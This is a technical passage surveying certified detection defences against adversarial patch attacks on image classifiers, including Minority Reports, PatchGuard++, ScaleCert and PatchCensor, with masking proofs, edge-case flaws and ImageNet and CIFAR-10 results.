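For the standard image and 64-pixel masks, this bound is 224/32 = 7 masks per side, or 49 in total. PatchCleanser covers every patch with 36, so 49 cannot be the minimum for the usual threat model. The bound is too high because Lyu and colleagues let the centre of the patch lie anywhere in the image. If a 32-pixel patch lies wholly inside the image, its centre is at least 16 pixels from each edge. The centre can then range over only 192 pixels, which requires 192/32 = 6 masks per side. Patches that overhang the edge don't require more masks, because their visible part always fits inside a patch that lies wholly within the image.

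If n now stands for the number of masks, PatchCleanser may have to classify on the order of n² copies of an attacked image, and CertMask only n. Lyu and colleagues present this reduction as a major advance, but PatchCleanser's appendix already describes a second algorithm that classifies a number of copies proportional to n, with the same certificates and slightly lower clean accuracy. The two methods also use different numbers of masks. For 32-pixel patches, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and sixfold coverage. Their formula then gives 42×28 = 1,176 masks, which is more than the 666 different copies that PatchCleanser can make from its 36 masks.

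The vote is a more serious problem. If the copies disagree and some label occurs exactly k times, CertMask outputs that label, assuming that it comes from the k copies in which a mask hides the patch. None of the four theorems covers or implies this step. In the earlier example of a stop sign with four masks, k is 1. If a patch changes the label of one copy to "speed limit" and leaves the other three at "stop", "speed limit" occurs exactly once, so the rule outputs it. With k = 6, an attacker would have to change exactly six copies. This may be difficult in practice, but a certificate has to hold even if an attacker manages it.

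The coverage results also apply to detection, where the unanimity rule needs each patch to be hidden only once. Detection already took time proportional to the number of masks, so CertMask does not speed it up. Under the unanimity rule, covering each patch several times adds computation and can only reduce the number of certificates. Other rules may need the extra coverage. *Minority Reports Defense*, for example, looks for 3×3 clusters of agreeing copies, so it needs several masks over each patch.

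The experiments in *CertMask* fit this reading. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and patches of 3% of the image, certified accuracy was 78.6% when each patch lay under one mask. It stayed at 78.6% when the same masks were used six times, as expected, because identical masked copies get identical labels. It fell to 74.0% with six shifted grids, which create new masked copies that must all be classified correctly.

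These figures look like detection certificates. For 2% patches, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, well above PatchCleanser's 62.1% for recovery but close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues had obtained for detection alone, using single masks and the same type of transformer. Judging by these numbers, Lyu and colleagues seem to have certified an image whenever all its singly masked copies were classified correctly. If so, their results are valid for a detector that raises an alert on any disagreement, but not for the recovery they claim.

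## Minority Reports, the first occlusion-grid detector

McCoyd and colleagues designed Minority Reports, the first masking detector, to hide each patch several times, although the unanimity rule gains nothing from hiding a patch more than once. They made each mask two pixels wider than the patch and moved it one pixel at a time, so that several neighbouring masks would hide the same patch. The detector then looks for groups of neighbouring masked copies that receive the same prediction.

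### From predictions to votes

McCoyd and colleagues explain the method using MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. To detect 5×5 patches, they slide a 7×7 grey window over the image. The window fits in 22 positions across and 22 down, which produces 484 masked copies. The detector records the base classifier's prediction for each copy in a 22×22 prediction grid, arranged by window position.

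The window centred on a patch in the middle of the image fully hides it, and so do the eight windows one pixel away, including diagonally. Their nine predictions form a 3×3 block in the grid. The attacker cannot influence these predictions, so all nine should still show the true digit, even if the patch changes the other 475. The scheme takes its name from this minority of predictions that stay correct.

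Since the trustworthy block is unknown, the detector examines all of them. A block votes for a class if all nine of its predictions are for that class, and otherwise it abstains. The votes of the 20×20 overlapping blocks form a second table, the voting grid. The detector never classifies the full image. It outputs a class if all the votes are for that class, and raises an alert if more than one class has votes.

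This rule is more lenient than the unanimity rule. If the base classifier misreads a single masked copy, up to nine blocks abstain, but none votes for the wrong class, so the detector raises no alert. The classifier must make the same mistake on nine neighbouring copies to cause a false alert. McCoyd and colleagues found that most clean digits gave a uniform prediction grid or one with a few scattered errors, but a few digits had clusters of errors large enough to cause a false alert. In one attack, a patch near the centre of a "1" changed most predictions to "2". The nine copies that hid the whole patch were still classified as "1", as was a ring of copies around them in which the window covered only part of the patch.

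A clean image gets a certificate if every block votes for the same class, with no abstentions. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one block consists entirely of copies that hide it, so that block still votes for the original class. The detector raises an alert if any other class receives a vote, and otherwise outputs the original class. A single abstention rules out the certificate, because the attacker could place the patch where the abstaining block is the only one whose copies all hide it.

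Every prediction belongs to some block, so the voting grid is full only if all 484 predictions agree. Voting therefore certifies exactly the images that the unanimity rule would certify with the same windows. The unanimity rule raises a false alert on every uncertified image that the classifier labels correctly, whereas the voting rule returns a label for many of them. An attack on such an image may go unnoticed.

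### Averaged votes and the threshold τ

In the full version of the defence, a block's vote depends on the classifier's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1. For each class, the detector takes the nine confidences in the block, drops the lowest, and averages the other eight. The block votes for the class if this average is at least τ, a threshold the defender chooses.

Suppose τ is 0.9, and the classifier gives the true class a confidence of 0.95 on eight copies and 0.05 on the ninth. The average of all nine is 0.85, which is below τ, but without the outlier it is 0.95, so the block votes. Under the original rule, it would have abstained. If the confidence were 0.8 on all nine copies, they would have agreed under the original rule, but now the block abstains because 0.8 is below τ.

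The detector still certifies an image only if every block votes for the same class. Because each block ignores its lowest score, the detector can now certify an image even if the classifier misclassifies an occasional masked copy, which the unanimity rule does not allow. The same proof works because a block whose nine copies all hide the patch has the same nine confidences before and after the attack.

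Raising τ makes blocks abstain more often. Clusters of low-confidence errors then no longer produce votes for a wrong class, so there are fewer false alerts and clean accuracy rises. However, every abstention loses a certificate, so certified accuracy falls. McCoyd and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a clean "3" that the classifier labels "5" when the window covers part of the upper left. The original rule finds votes for both digits and raises an alert. With τ = 0.9, the blocks in that area abstain and the detector correctly outputs "3". But they point out that it would also miss a real patch in that area. It would still catch one in the lower right, because the blocks that hide it vote confidently for "3".

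### The gap at the edge of the image

The certificate depends on the claim that some 3×3 block is out of the attacker's reach "wherever the sticker is placed". This is false near the edge, as the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021) pointed out in a note published with the code for PatchCleanser.

A 7-pixel window hides a 5-pixel patch along one side of the image if it starts at the same pixel as the patch, or one or two pixels before it. A patch that starts at pixel 0 would need windows starting at −2, −1 and 0 to be hidden three times, but only the last of these lies inside the image. For a 28-pixel side, the count is:

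| Patch starts at pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 to 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows that hide it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In two dimensions, only one window covers a patch in the corner, instead of nine. Counting blocks also shows that some positions are unprotected. The nine windows of a block have only one 5×5 square in common, so each block protects exactly one patch position. There are 400 blocks but 24×24 = 576 positions, so 176 positions (31%) have no block. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, 208 of 784 positions (27%) are unprotected.

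Consider a patch in the top-left corner of a certified image of a cat. The top-left block contains the copy that hides the patch completely and eight copies that leave part of it visible. This is how many of the patch's 25 pixels remain in view in each:

| | Window starts at column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Row 1** | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| **Row 2** | 10 | 13 | 16 |

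Suppose the patch makes the classifier output "truck" whenever at least 16 of its pixels are visible. Under the original voting rule, the top-left block can no longer vote for "cat", because the classifier now labels its last copy "truck". Every other block also has a copy that shows at least 16 of the patch's pixels, so none can vote for "cat" either. Most blocks vote for "truck", no other class gets a vote, and the detector outputs "truck" without an alert. An attacker may not be able to make such a patch for a given image, but the certificate was supposed to rule out this outcome.

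As published, the proof covers only patches that stay at least two pixels away from every edge. McCoyd and colleagues give the size of the prediction grid as 22×22, which leaves no room for windows that overlap the edge, and their security argument does not treat the edge separately. The experiments might have used such windows, but the paper does not mention them. The work comes from David Wagner's research group at Berkeley, whose public code list does not include an implementation that could settle the matter.

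The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group fixes this by starting the windows at (−2, −2), so that the first ones lie partly outside the image. If the windows also run two pixels past the opposite edges, an MNIST image has 26 window positions per side and 24×24 = 576 blocks, one for each patch position. The number of masked copies then rises from 484 to 676 for MNIST and from 676 to 900 for CIFAR-10. The additional blocks also have to vote for the right class, so with the same classifier and threshold the fix can lower certified accuracy but not raise it. The loss may be small, since the new windows hide only the margins of the image.

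The unanimity rule doesn't need this repair, because it requires only one copy that hides the patch, and the windows inside the frame provide one even in the corners. A defender who uses the original voting rule could therefore switch to unanimity and keep every certificate, but would get more false alerts. Switching from the averaged vote could lose certificates, because that rule may have certified images on which some copies disagree.

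### Results from 2020

McCoyd and colleagues tested the averaged vote on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They used ordinary convolutional networks that they had trained on partly hidden images. For each collection they ran four trials, each time training on 90% of the images and measuring on the remaining 5,000 or 6,000. Clean accuracy here includes only images that received the correct label without an alert. The patches were 5×5 pixels, and each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent:

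| Images | High τ | Middle τ | Low τ | Interval bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 43.8 | 90.6 / 62.1 | 78.8 / 77.6 | 47.8 / 30.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.9 / 42.0 | 93.0 / 69.4 | 85.4 / 84.3 | not tested |
| MNIST | 99.4 / 64.2 | 99.0 / 75.8 | 95.1 / 94.9 | 92.9 / 62.0 |

With a high threshold, the defence barely reduces accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network was 92.5% accurate on its own, and *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, McCoyd's dissertation, gives a false-positive rate of 0.2% for this setting. But nearly half of all images get a correct answer without a certificate. With a low threshold, almost every correct answer is also certified, but clean accuracy is 13.7 percentage points lower than that of the network alone.

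The middle threshold seems to offer the best tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, moving from the high threshold to the middle one lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises certified accuracy by 18.3. Moving from the middle to the low threshold lowers clean accuracy by another 11.8 points and raises certified accuracy by only 15.5. The other two datasets show the same pattern. It is clearest on Fashion-MNIST, where moving from the high threshold to the middle one lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises certified accuracy by 27.4.

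In 2020 these figures were far better than those Chiang and colleagues had obtained with interval bound propagation. The comparison is uneven, though, because interval bound propagation certifies recovery, which is a stronger guarantee than detection. Levine and Feizi's recovery defence from the same year came closer on CIFAR-10. All the certified figures for Minority Reports also depend on the faulty step at the edge, so they are proven only for patches at least two pixels from the edge.

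McCoyd and colleagues also measured how vulnerable such networks are without a defence. For each image, they chose one of the least likely classes as the target, tried the patch in every position, and adjusted it in up to 150 steps. On MNIST, 4×4 patches succeeded on 19% of the images, 6×6 patches on 45%, and 8×8 patches on 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, 5×5 patches succeeded on half of the images. Many undefended images withstood this attack, and for MNIST their share may well be similar to the 64.2% that the detector certified at its highest threshold. But causing any wrong label is easier than causing a particular one, and these experiments did not test stronger attacks.

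The method extends to other patch shapes if the defender knows them in advance. For a rectangle, the window again needs to be two pixels taller and wider than the patch. For any other shape, McCoyd and colleagues shift the shape by up to one pixel in each direction, which gives nine versions, and use their combined area as the window.

### Larger images

A stride of one pixel is practical on small images but too slow on large ones. For 32×32 patches on a 224×224 image, the window would be 34 pixels wide and have 191 positions per side, so each image would require 36,481 masked copies and about ten minutes of computation.

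McCoyd and colleagues propose moving the window s pixels at a time instead. If a patch of width p lines up with the stride, a window p + 2s pixels wide is large enough that nine window positions hide the patch. Because an attacker can place the patch out of line with the stride, McCoyd and colleagues add another s pixels, for a width of p + 3s. In their example, CIFAR-10 at twice its resolution, the patch would be 10×10 pixels and the window, with a stride of two, would be 16×16.

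This is one pixel more than necessary. Each window hides patches that start at any of m − p + 1 positions. For three consecutive windows to hide every patch, those positions must span three strides, so m = p + 3s − 1, or 15 pixels in the example. With s = 1 this gives p + 2, the width that McCoyd and colleagues used on small images. The problem at the edge also grows with the stride, because fewer than three windows cover patches that start within the first 2s pixels, unless the windows extend past the frame.

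With 64-pixel windows on the standard image, the threefold overlap reduces the stride from the 33 pixels that the unanimity rule allows to 11. Including the windows that extend past the edge, this takes 20 windows per side, or 400 masked copies instead of 36. To keep the 33-pixel stride, the defender would need windows 130 pixels wide, each hiding a third of the image.

McCoyd and colleagues did not test their proposal on large images. When Xiang and colleagues later ran Minority Reports on ImageNet for comparison with PatchCleanser, they left out the blocks and counted the prediction for each masked copy separately. According to the note by the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group, grouping the predictions improved the results significantly with the original, insecure windows, but made little difference at a given stride once the windows properly covered the edge. Part of the apparent benefit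 of the blocks on ImageNet therefore came from ignoring patches at the edge.

The simplified detector reached its certified accuracy of 74.3% only by lowering its clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues tuned it to a clean accuracy of around 84%, it certified about 60% of the images, roughly as many as PatchCleanser certifies for recovery. Huang and colleagues later adapted Minority Reports to ResNet-50 as a baseline for their own detector.

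## Masking features in networks with small receptive fields

Minority Reports runs the whole network once for every masked copy of an image. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *ScaleCert* that, for 32×32 patches on ImageNet, this takes about 49 seconds per image on a V100 graphics card, even with many copies processed in parallel. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take about four weeks.

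Running the network on every masked copy of an image repeats most of the computation, because neighbouring copies differ only at the edges of the mask. Xiang and Mittal's PatchGuard++ avoids this by running the network once, on the unmasked image, and masking the resulting features instead of the pixels. This is only safe if the patch cannot affect any feature outside the mask, so each feature must depend on only a small part of the image.

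### How many features a patch can reach

A convolutional network's last features form a grid, called the feature map, which a short final step turns into a label. PatchGuard++ uses BagNet-33, one of a family of networks that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50, which combine neighbouring features, with 1×1 filters, which do not. Each final feature of BagNet-33 therefore has a receptive field of only 33×33 pixels. The network scores the classes separately for each of these squares and averages the scores.

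To find out how large the masks must be, consider one row of the image. Let r be the width of the receptive field and s the stride, here the number of pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring features. Feature number i then depends on pixels i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch of width p that starts at pixel a can change this feature only if i·s lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, of which at most one in every s, rounded up, is a multiple of s. A patch can therefore corrupt at most

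w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

neighbouring features in each direction, and a mask of w×w features can always cover them.

Xiang and Mittal give this formula but not the stride. In the standard BagNet the stride is 8 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch gives w = (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8. A 224-pixel image has 24 receptive fields per side, or 576 features. The patch can corrupt at most 64 of them, or one ninth. If the 8×8 mask moves one feature at a time, it has 17×17 = 289 positions.

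Each of these masks completely hides a square of 39×39 pixels, the same width that the formula for pixel masks gives for a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8. But the 64 masked features also depend on surrounding pixels, in a square 89 pixels wide, so masking them loses information about the surroundings that the remaining features only partly preserve. Small patches still need large masks because the receptive field largely determines the mask size, and even a single corrupted pixel requires a mask of 5×5 features.

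The method does not work with an ordinary deep network such as ResNet-50, which has a receptive field of 483 pixels, a stride of 32 and a 7×7 feature map. For a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives w = ⌈514/32⌉ = 17, more than twice the width of the map. The only mask certain to cover every corrupted feature therefore hides the entire map, leaving nothing to classify. With a smaller mask, some visible features could still depend on the patch, and the proof would fail because the masked copies of the clean and patched images might differ.

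### PatchGuard++

PatchGuard++ relaxes the unanimity rule with a confidence threshold τ. If the network labels a masked copy differently from the full image, the method raises an alert only if the network's confidence in the copy's label exceeds τ. Otherwise, the method counts the copy as an abstention.

```
DETECT(z)
  u = feature map of z;  a = label of u
  for every window W:
      b, c = label and confidence of u with W set to zero
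      if b ≠ a and c > τ:  return ALERT
  return a

CERTIFY(x, y)
  u = feature map of x
  for every window W:
      b, c = label and confidence of u with W set to zero
      if b ≠ y or c ≤ τ:  return "no certificate"
  return "certified"
```

The certificate is stricter than before, since every masked copy must have the true label y with a confidence above τ. The proof hardly changes. Some window covers all the corrupted features, so the copy masked by that window still has label y with a confidence above τ. If the patch gives the full image any other label, the disagreement triggers the alert.

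The threshold reduces false alerts but also makes uncertified images easier to attack. Suppose the model labels one copy of a clean stop sign "yield" with a confidence of 0.6, and τ is 0.7. The copy abstains, so the detector gives the correct answer without an alert. An attacker can place a patch where only that copy's window hides it. Under the unanimity rule, the patch would have to make the model label the full image "yield" as well to avoid an alert. With the threshold, the patch can produce any label without an alert, provided that the other copies either agree with that label or stay below the threshold.

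Xiang and Mittal tested the detector with patches of the usual sizes. Clean accuracy again counts only correct labels without an alert. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent:

| τ | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9 / 87.7 | 62.9 / 28.0 | 84.8 / 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 96.6 / 90.2 | 62.7 / 32.0 | 82.5 / 71.7 |
| 0.6 | 96.1 / 91.8 | 62.1 / 35.5 | 80.2 / 74.3 |
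| 0.5 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 60.9 / 39.0 | 78.0 / 76.3 |
| 0.3 | not given | 56.1 / 45.4 | not given |

On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises certified accuracy by 11.0 points. Lowering τ further to 0.3 reduces clean accuracy by another 4.8 points and raises certified accuracy by only 6.4 more. At τ = 0 the rule becomes the unanimity rule, under which clean and certified accuracy are nearly equal, so both must lie between 45.4% and 56.1%.

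At τ = 0.5, with the same network type and patch size, about 97% of the correct answers on ImageNette are certified, but only 64% of those on ImageNet are. The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds, and a network that divides its confidence among several of them may not exceed 0.5 for any one.

PatchGuard, an earlier recovery defence from the same Princeton group, also used a BagNet and reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet. PatchGuard++ with τ = 0.3 has similar clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 19.4 points higher.

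For CIFAR-10, Xiang and Mittal enlarged the images from 32×32 to 192×192 pixels, which turns a 5-pixel patch into a 30-pixel one. The mask is again 8×8 features, but the feature map is only 20×20, so each mask hides 16% of it. The results at τ = 0.5 are close to those of Minority Reports with its low threshold. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation.

### ScaleCert

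With their detector, ScaleCert, Han and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy of an ordinary network. ScaleCert uses ResNet-50 on ImageNet and discards most of the features near the input instead of restricting the receptive field. Huang and colleagues still group it with PatchGuard++ as a method based on small receptive fields.

The idea comes from an experiment on 10,000 ImageNet images. Han and colleagues located the 200 positions with the largest feature values in the first layer. These positions formed a single cluster in about three quarters of the patched images, but were spread over several clusters in most clean images. Han and colleagues reason that a small patch must produce strong signals from the start, or its effect will fade in the later layers.

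ScaleCert processes an image as follows:

1. At each position in the first layer, it adds up the activations of all the filters. It keeps the positions with the highest sums, between 10% and 20% of the total in the experiments, and discards the rest.
2. It traces the remaining positions back to the pixels that can influence them. These pixels form the search region. Windows that lie wholly outside it need no test, because hiding them should not change the label.
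3. It hides each of the other windows in turn and classifies the result, selecting the strongest positions afresh each time. Han and colleagues also set the first-layer features under the window to the lowest value in the map, so that the hidden area cannot be among the strongest.
4. It compares the labels. If some copies disagree with the full image, it raises an alert when a 3×3 block of neighbouring windows agrees on another label, or when the majority label differs from that of the full image. Otherwise it outputs the full image's label.

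Unlike PatchGuard++, ScaleCert masks pixels as well as features, and it has to run the network again for every window. To save time, it merges windows that overlap heavily. In one test with 2% patches, 36 merged windows took 306 milliseconds per image.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned the network with the pruning in place and with windows hidden at random. The pruned ResNet-50 was about 75% accurate by itself. They compared it with PatchGuard++ on ImageNet for several patch sizes. The mask widths in this table follow from the formula, and each pair again gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent:

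| Patch area | BagNet-33 mask, in features | PatchGuard++ | ScaleCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7×7 | 61.8 / 36.3 | 62.8 / 60.4 |
| 2% | 8×8 | 61.6 / 33.9 | 58.5 / 55.4 |
| 3% | 9×9 | 61.5 / 31.1 | 56.4 / 52.8 |
| 5% | 11×11 | 61.4 / 25.3 | 54.0 / 48.7 |
| 8% | 12×12 | 61.5 / 22.2 | 50.6 / 42.7 |

ScaleCert's certified accuracy is more than 20 points higher than PatchGuard++'s in most rows. Pruning does not seem to be the direct cause, since ScaleCert's certified accuracy with 1% patches rose from 56.0% to 60.4% as the share of positions kept rose from 10% to 20%. The advantage may come mainly from ResNet-50, which can use the whole image. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, ScaleCert is only slightly ahead, at 75.3% to PatchGuard++'s 74.1%.

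### Whether ScaleCert's certificates hold

Zhou and colleagues write in their HiCert report that ScaleCert gives no deterministic guarantee. Their only explanation is that the ScaleCert paper itself shows that the strategy can be broken, but they cite no passage. They may mean Han and colleagues' remark in that paper that the algorithm "may be incapable of rare examples that violate our assumption". Han and colleagues never say what the assumption is.

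They may also mean an experiment in which the attacker kept the patch's first-layer activations low. The detection rate fell from 99.8% to 82.1%, while the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%. But the detector was a simpler one that looks for windows full of strong features, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

The problem with the proof comes from the alert rule and the choice of windows, not from pruning itself. The proof for the unanimity rule requires only that a classifier give identical images the same label, and pruning preserves this because identical images have the same strongest positions.

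Han and colleagues make each window two pixels wider than the patch and argue that at least nine windows then hide it. As in Minority Reports, this is false near the edge unless some windows extend past the frame, which the paper does not mention. A patch in the corner may lie fully under only one window. If only the copy masked by that window keeps the true label, it cannot form a 3×3 block and the other copies outvote it, so ScaleCert outputs the wrong label without an alert. Merging windows exposes many more patch positions to this failure, because many positions away from the edge then also lie fully under only one window.

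The windows may also depend on the input. According to the paper, ScaleCert computes a search region from the image and merges the windows that overlap it. A patch with strong activations can change this region and so perhaps change how the windows merge. The window that hides the patch might then be one that certification never tried on the clean image. The published proof covers only the original windows.

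This second problem does not seem to have arisen in practice. For 2% patches, Han and colleagues list 25 windows of 77 pixels, 36 of 64 pixels and 64 of 58 pixels. A regular grid over the whole image needs exactly these numbers of windows at those sizes, so the experiments probably used fixed grids.

If they did, the certified accuracies are valid for a detector that raises an alert on any disagreement, because ScaleCert's certificate already requires the true label under every window that matters. Clean accuracy would fall, since such a detector raises an alert on every correctly classified image without a certificate. With 36 windows, it would drop from 59.8% to the certified figure of 55.2%. Zhou and colleagues are therefore right about the published algorithm, but a stricter alert rule and a fixed set of windows would fix it while lowering clean accuracy by a few points.

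### What local features cost

Han and colleagues report in an appendix that BagNet's accuracy is about 20 points lower than an ordinary ResNet's. The results on ImageNet fit this. PatchGuard++ classifies at most 62.9% of clean images correctly, while the ResNet-50 that Zhou and colleagues used for HiCert classifies 80.4% correctly. Certified accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy of the base classifier, so BagNet's lower accuracy limits the certified accuracy of any detector built on it. The loss matters less when the classes are easy to tell apart, as the ImageNette results show.

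Huang and colleagues studied why local evidence falls short, using two recovery defences that classify small parts of an image and combine the results. They shrank the CIFAR-10 pictures, padded them back to their original size and retrained the networks. The winning label led the runner-up by less when the object was smaller, because most parts of the image contained too little of it. They also examined images that the defences classified correctly but could not certify. The defences typically confused dogs with cats, cars with trucks, and frogs with birds, which people may also find hard to tell apart from a small fragment. A detector needs predictions on the masked copies to agree, rather than a large lead in a vote, but a BagNet limits it to the same kind of local evidence.

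Pixel masks avoid this limit because the network can use everything outside the mask. They also need no access to the network's internals, so PatchCleanser can use any image classifier. Xiang and colleagues reported 74.3% for detection on ImageNet, compared with at most 45.4% for PatchGuard++. Much of this gap seems to come from the difference in networks. When Zhou and colleagues later applied the PatchGuard++ alert rule to a modern transformer with pixel masks, certified accuracy at τ = 0.5 rose from 39.0% to 61.4%.

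The original reason for masking features, saving computation, had also weakened, since larger pixel masks need only a few dozen runs of the network. PatchGuard++ still needs only one run, but Zhou and colleagues report in *CrossCert* that later detectors used vision transformers instead.

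## Masking tokens in vision transformers

PatchGuard++ can mask the final features of a BagNet because a patch reaches only some of them. In a vision transformer, every token takes in information from all the others in the first layer, so a patch can affect all the final features. The detector therefore has to run the network again for each mask, as it does with pixel masks. But a transformer can compute a label from only some of the tokens, so the detector can leave out the masked tokens instead of painting a square over the image.

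### Leaving tokens out

A vision transformer adds numbers that encode each tile's position to that tile's token. It also includes a class token, which does not correspond to any tile. After the last layer, the network computes the label from the class token alone.

The attention in each layer starts with a score s_ij for every pair of tokens, which determines how much token i takes from token j. The network converts the scores into weights

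a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where the sum runs over all tokens k, so the weights for token i add up to 1. The network then averages the information from all the tokens, using these weights, and adds the result to token i.

To hide token j, the detector replaces s_ij with minus infinity for every i. Since exp(−∞) is zero, token j gets no weight, and the other weights grow in proportion. If token i attends to three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the third changes the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

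Masking a token hides a patch completely only if the detector masks it in every layer. Suppose the patch lies in a single tile, and the detector masks that tile's token in the first layer but not in the second. After the first layer, the patch has not affected the other tokens, but the masked token still contains the patch's content because a layer adds to a token rather than replacing it. In the second layer, the other tokens take in that content, and masking in later layers cannot remove it. Leaving any one layer unmasked is therefore enough for the patch to reach the class token.

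The proof of the unanimity rule holds if the mask applies in every layer. Before the first layer, each visible token depends only on its own tile, so the clean and patched images have identical visible tokens. Each layer computes the new visible tokens from the old visible tokens alone, so they remain identical through the last layer. The class token is one of them, so the label is identical too. Some transformers instead compute the label from the average of all the final tokens, in which case the detector must also leave the hidden tokens out of the average.

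In *ViP*, Li and colleagues delete the hidden tokens before the first layer. The visible tokens go through the same calculation as before, so the guarantee is the same. The network also has slightly less to compute, since a mask of 3×3 tokens leaves 187 of the 196.

A convolutional network cannot omit the hidden region of an image, because each filter has a fixed number of inputs and something has to fill them. Filling the region with a grey square adds edges and a flat area that were not in the scene, and the filters respond to them. Huang and Li (2021), in *Zero-Shot Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches with Vision Transformers*, argue that a transformer tolerates the loss of a few tiles better than a convolutional network does, because the remaining tokens stop attending to the missing ones and still exchange information across the whole image.

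### PatchCensor

Huang and Li called their detector PatchVeto because the one prediction that excludes the patch can veto the attacker's label, even if the patch changes all the others. They later expanded the paper with Lei Ma and renamed the detector PatchCensor.

PatchCensor applies the unanimity rule to a publicly available transformer, ViT-B/16, whose tiles are 16 pixels wide. To defend against a different patch size, the defender changes only the masks.

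The network needs no training on masked images. The method keeps the network's label for the full image, so clean accuracy on ImageNet is the same as the network's, 81.8%, if a correct label with an alert counts as correct.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues built MR+, an adaptation of Minority Reports that uses a pretrained ResNet-50. MR+ hides squares in the same positions as PatchCensor, which makes it practical on ImageNet, but it hides pixels, not tokens. The ResNet-50 is almost as accurate as the transformer on clean images, at 80.6%. This table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, when neither network has had any training on masked images:

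| Largest patch, share of image | PatchCensor | MR+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.0 | 62.7 | 9.3 |
| 2.0% | 67.2 | 56.0 | 11.2 |
| 4.6% | 61.9 | 49.5 | 12.4 |
| 8.2% | 56.4 | 42.9 | 13.5 |
| 12.8% | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| 18.4% | 44.1 | 30.1 | 14.0 |
| 25.0% | 37.1 | 24.1 | 13.0 |

The difference in clean accuracy is only 1.2 points, so it cannot explain much of the gap. The transformer's predictions are more consistent when part of the image is missing. As patches grow from the smallest size to the largest, PatchCensor loses about half of its certified accuracy and MR+ loses more than 60%.

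The transformer was also ahead on the other three collections that Huang and colleagues tested. They first trained both networks to recognise the new classes, again without masks. With 2% patches, PatchCensor certified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images and MR+ 68.5%. On Food-101, which contains photographs of 101 dishes, the figures were 72.3% and 60.4%.

Traffic signs were much harder to certify. On GTSRB, the transformer labeled 97.4% of clean images correctly, but PatchCensor certified only 40.9% of them with 2% patches and 6.7% with 25% patches. MR+ certified 22.0% and 4.1%. High clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many images a detector will certify. Huang and colleagues suggest that few images were certified because the sign fills most of the picture, so a mask is likely to hide part of it. They recommend training on masked images in such cases.

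Small objects are also harder to certify. In Huang and colleagues' test with shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures, PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% at full size to 66.6% at 20×20 pixels. PatchGuard, which relies on local features, fell from 53.2% to 10.8%. Among ImageNet photographs with marked bounding boxes, PatchCensor certified 51.0% of the fifth with the smallest objects, and PatchGuard certified 18.7%. PatchGuard had the harder task, since it certifies recovery. Even so, its much steeper decline on the shrunken pictures suggests that access to the whole image matters most when the object is small.

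### Answers without an alert

With masks for 2% patches, PatchCensor predicted the same label for the full image and every masked copy on 73.5% of clean ImageNet images. This label was correct for 91.4% of those images. It was wrong for the rest, which made up 6.3% of all the images, and the detector returned it without an alert.

With masks for 25% patches, unanimous predictions were rarer, at 39.1%, but 94.8% of them were correct. Large masks therefore also work as a stricter test of the network's confidence. They give more reliable answers to users who can tolerate frequent alerts, but most of the images that the network labels correctly now cause an alert.

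### Model size, token size and speed

Classifying all the masked copies takes time, even when a graphics card processes them in parallel. On a V100 card, Huang and Li measured about 12 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction, 240 milliseconds with the 169 masks for the smallest patches, and 126 milliseconds with the 49 masks for the largest; MR+ was faster.

Huang and colleagues then compared transformers of three sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images, without training them on masks:

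| Transformer | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 80.5% |
| Base | 87 million | 80.9% |
| Large | 304 million | 82.2% |

Huang and colleagues were surprised that the small network had the highest certified accuracy. It was also the fastest, with a latency similar to that of MR+. The large network certified slightly more images than the base network. The researchers suggest that the small network may have overfitted the training images less and so become less sensitive to masking. They point to an earlier study in which the smallest transformer also stayed accurate when many tiles were missing.

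This is weak evidence for preferring small networks in general. With 1,000 images, each certified accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, and three networks are too few to show a trend. The networks' training may also have differed. For recovery, Li and colleagues found the opposite. A large transformer they had trained on partial images had a certified accuracy about 5 points higher than a base one.

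Token size had little effect on certified accuracy but a large effect on speed. If the tiles are 32 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has only 49 of them, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 2×2. The detector then needs 36 masked copies of 49 tokens each instead of 144 copies of 196, which cuts the total number of tokens to one sixteenth. This version was even faster than MR+. Its drawbacks are coarser steps in patch size and larger masks, which each hide 8.2% of the image instead of 4.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that PatchCensor works best with a small network and large tokens.

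### ViP and masked autoencoders

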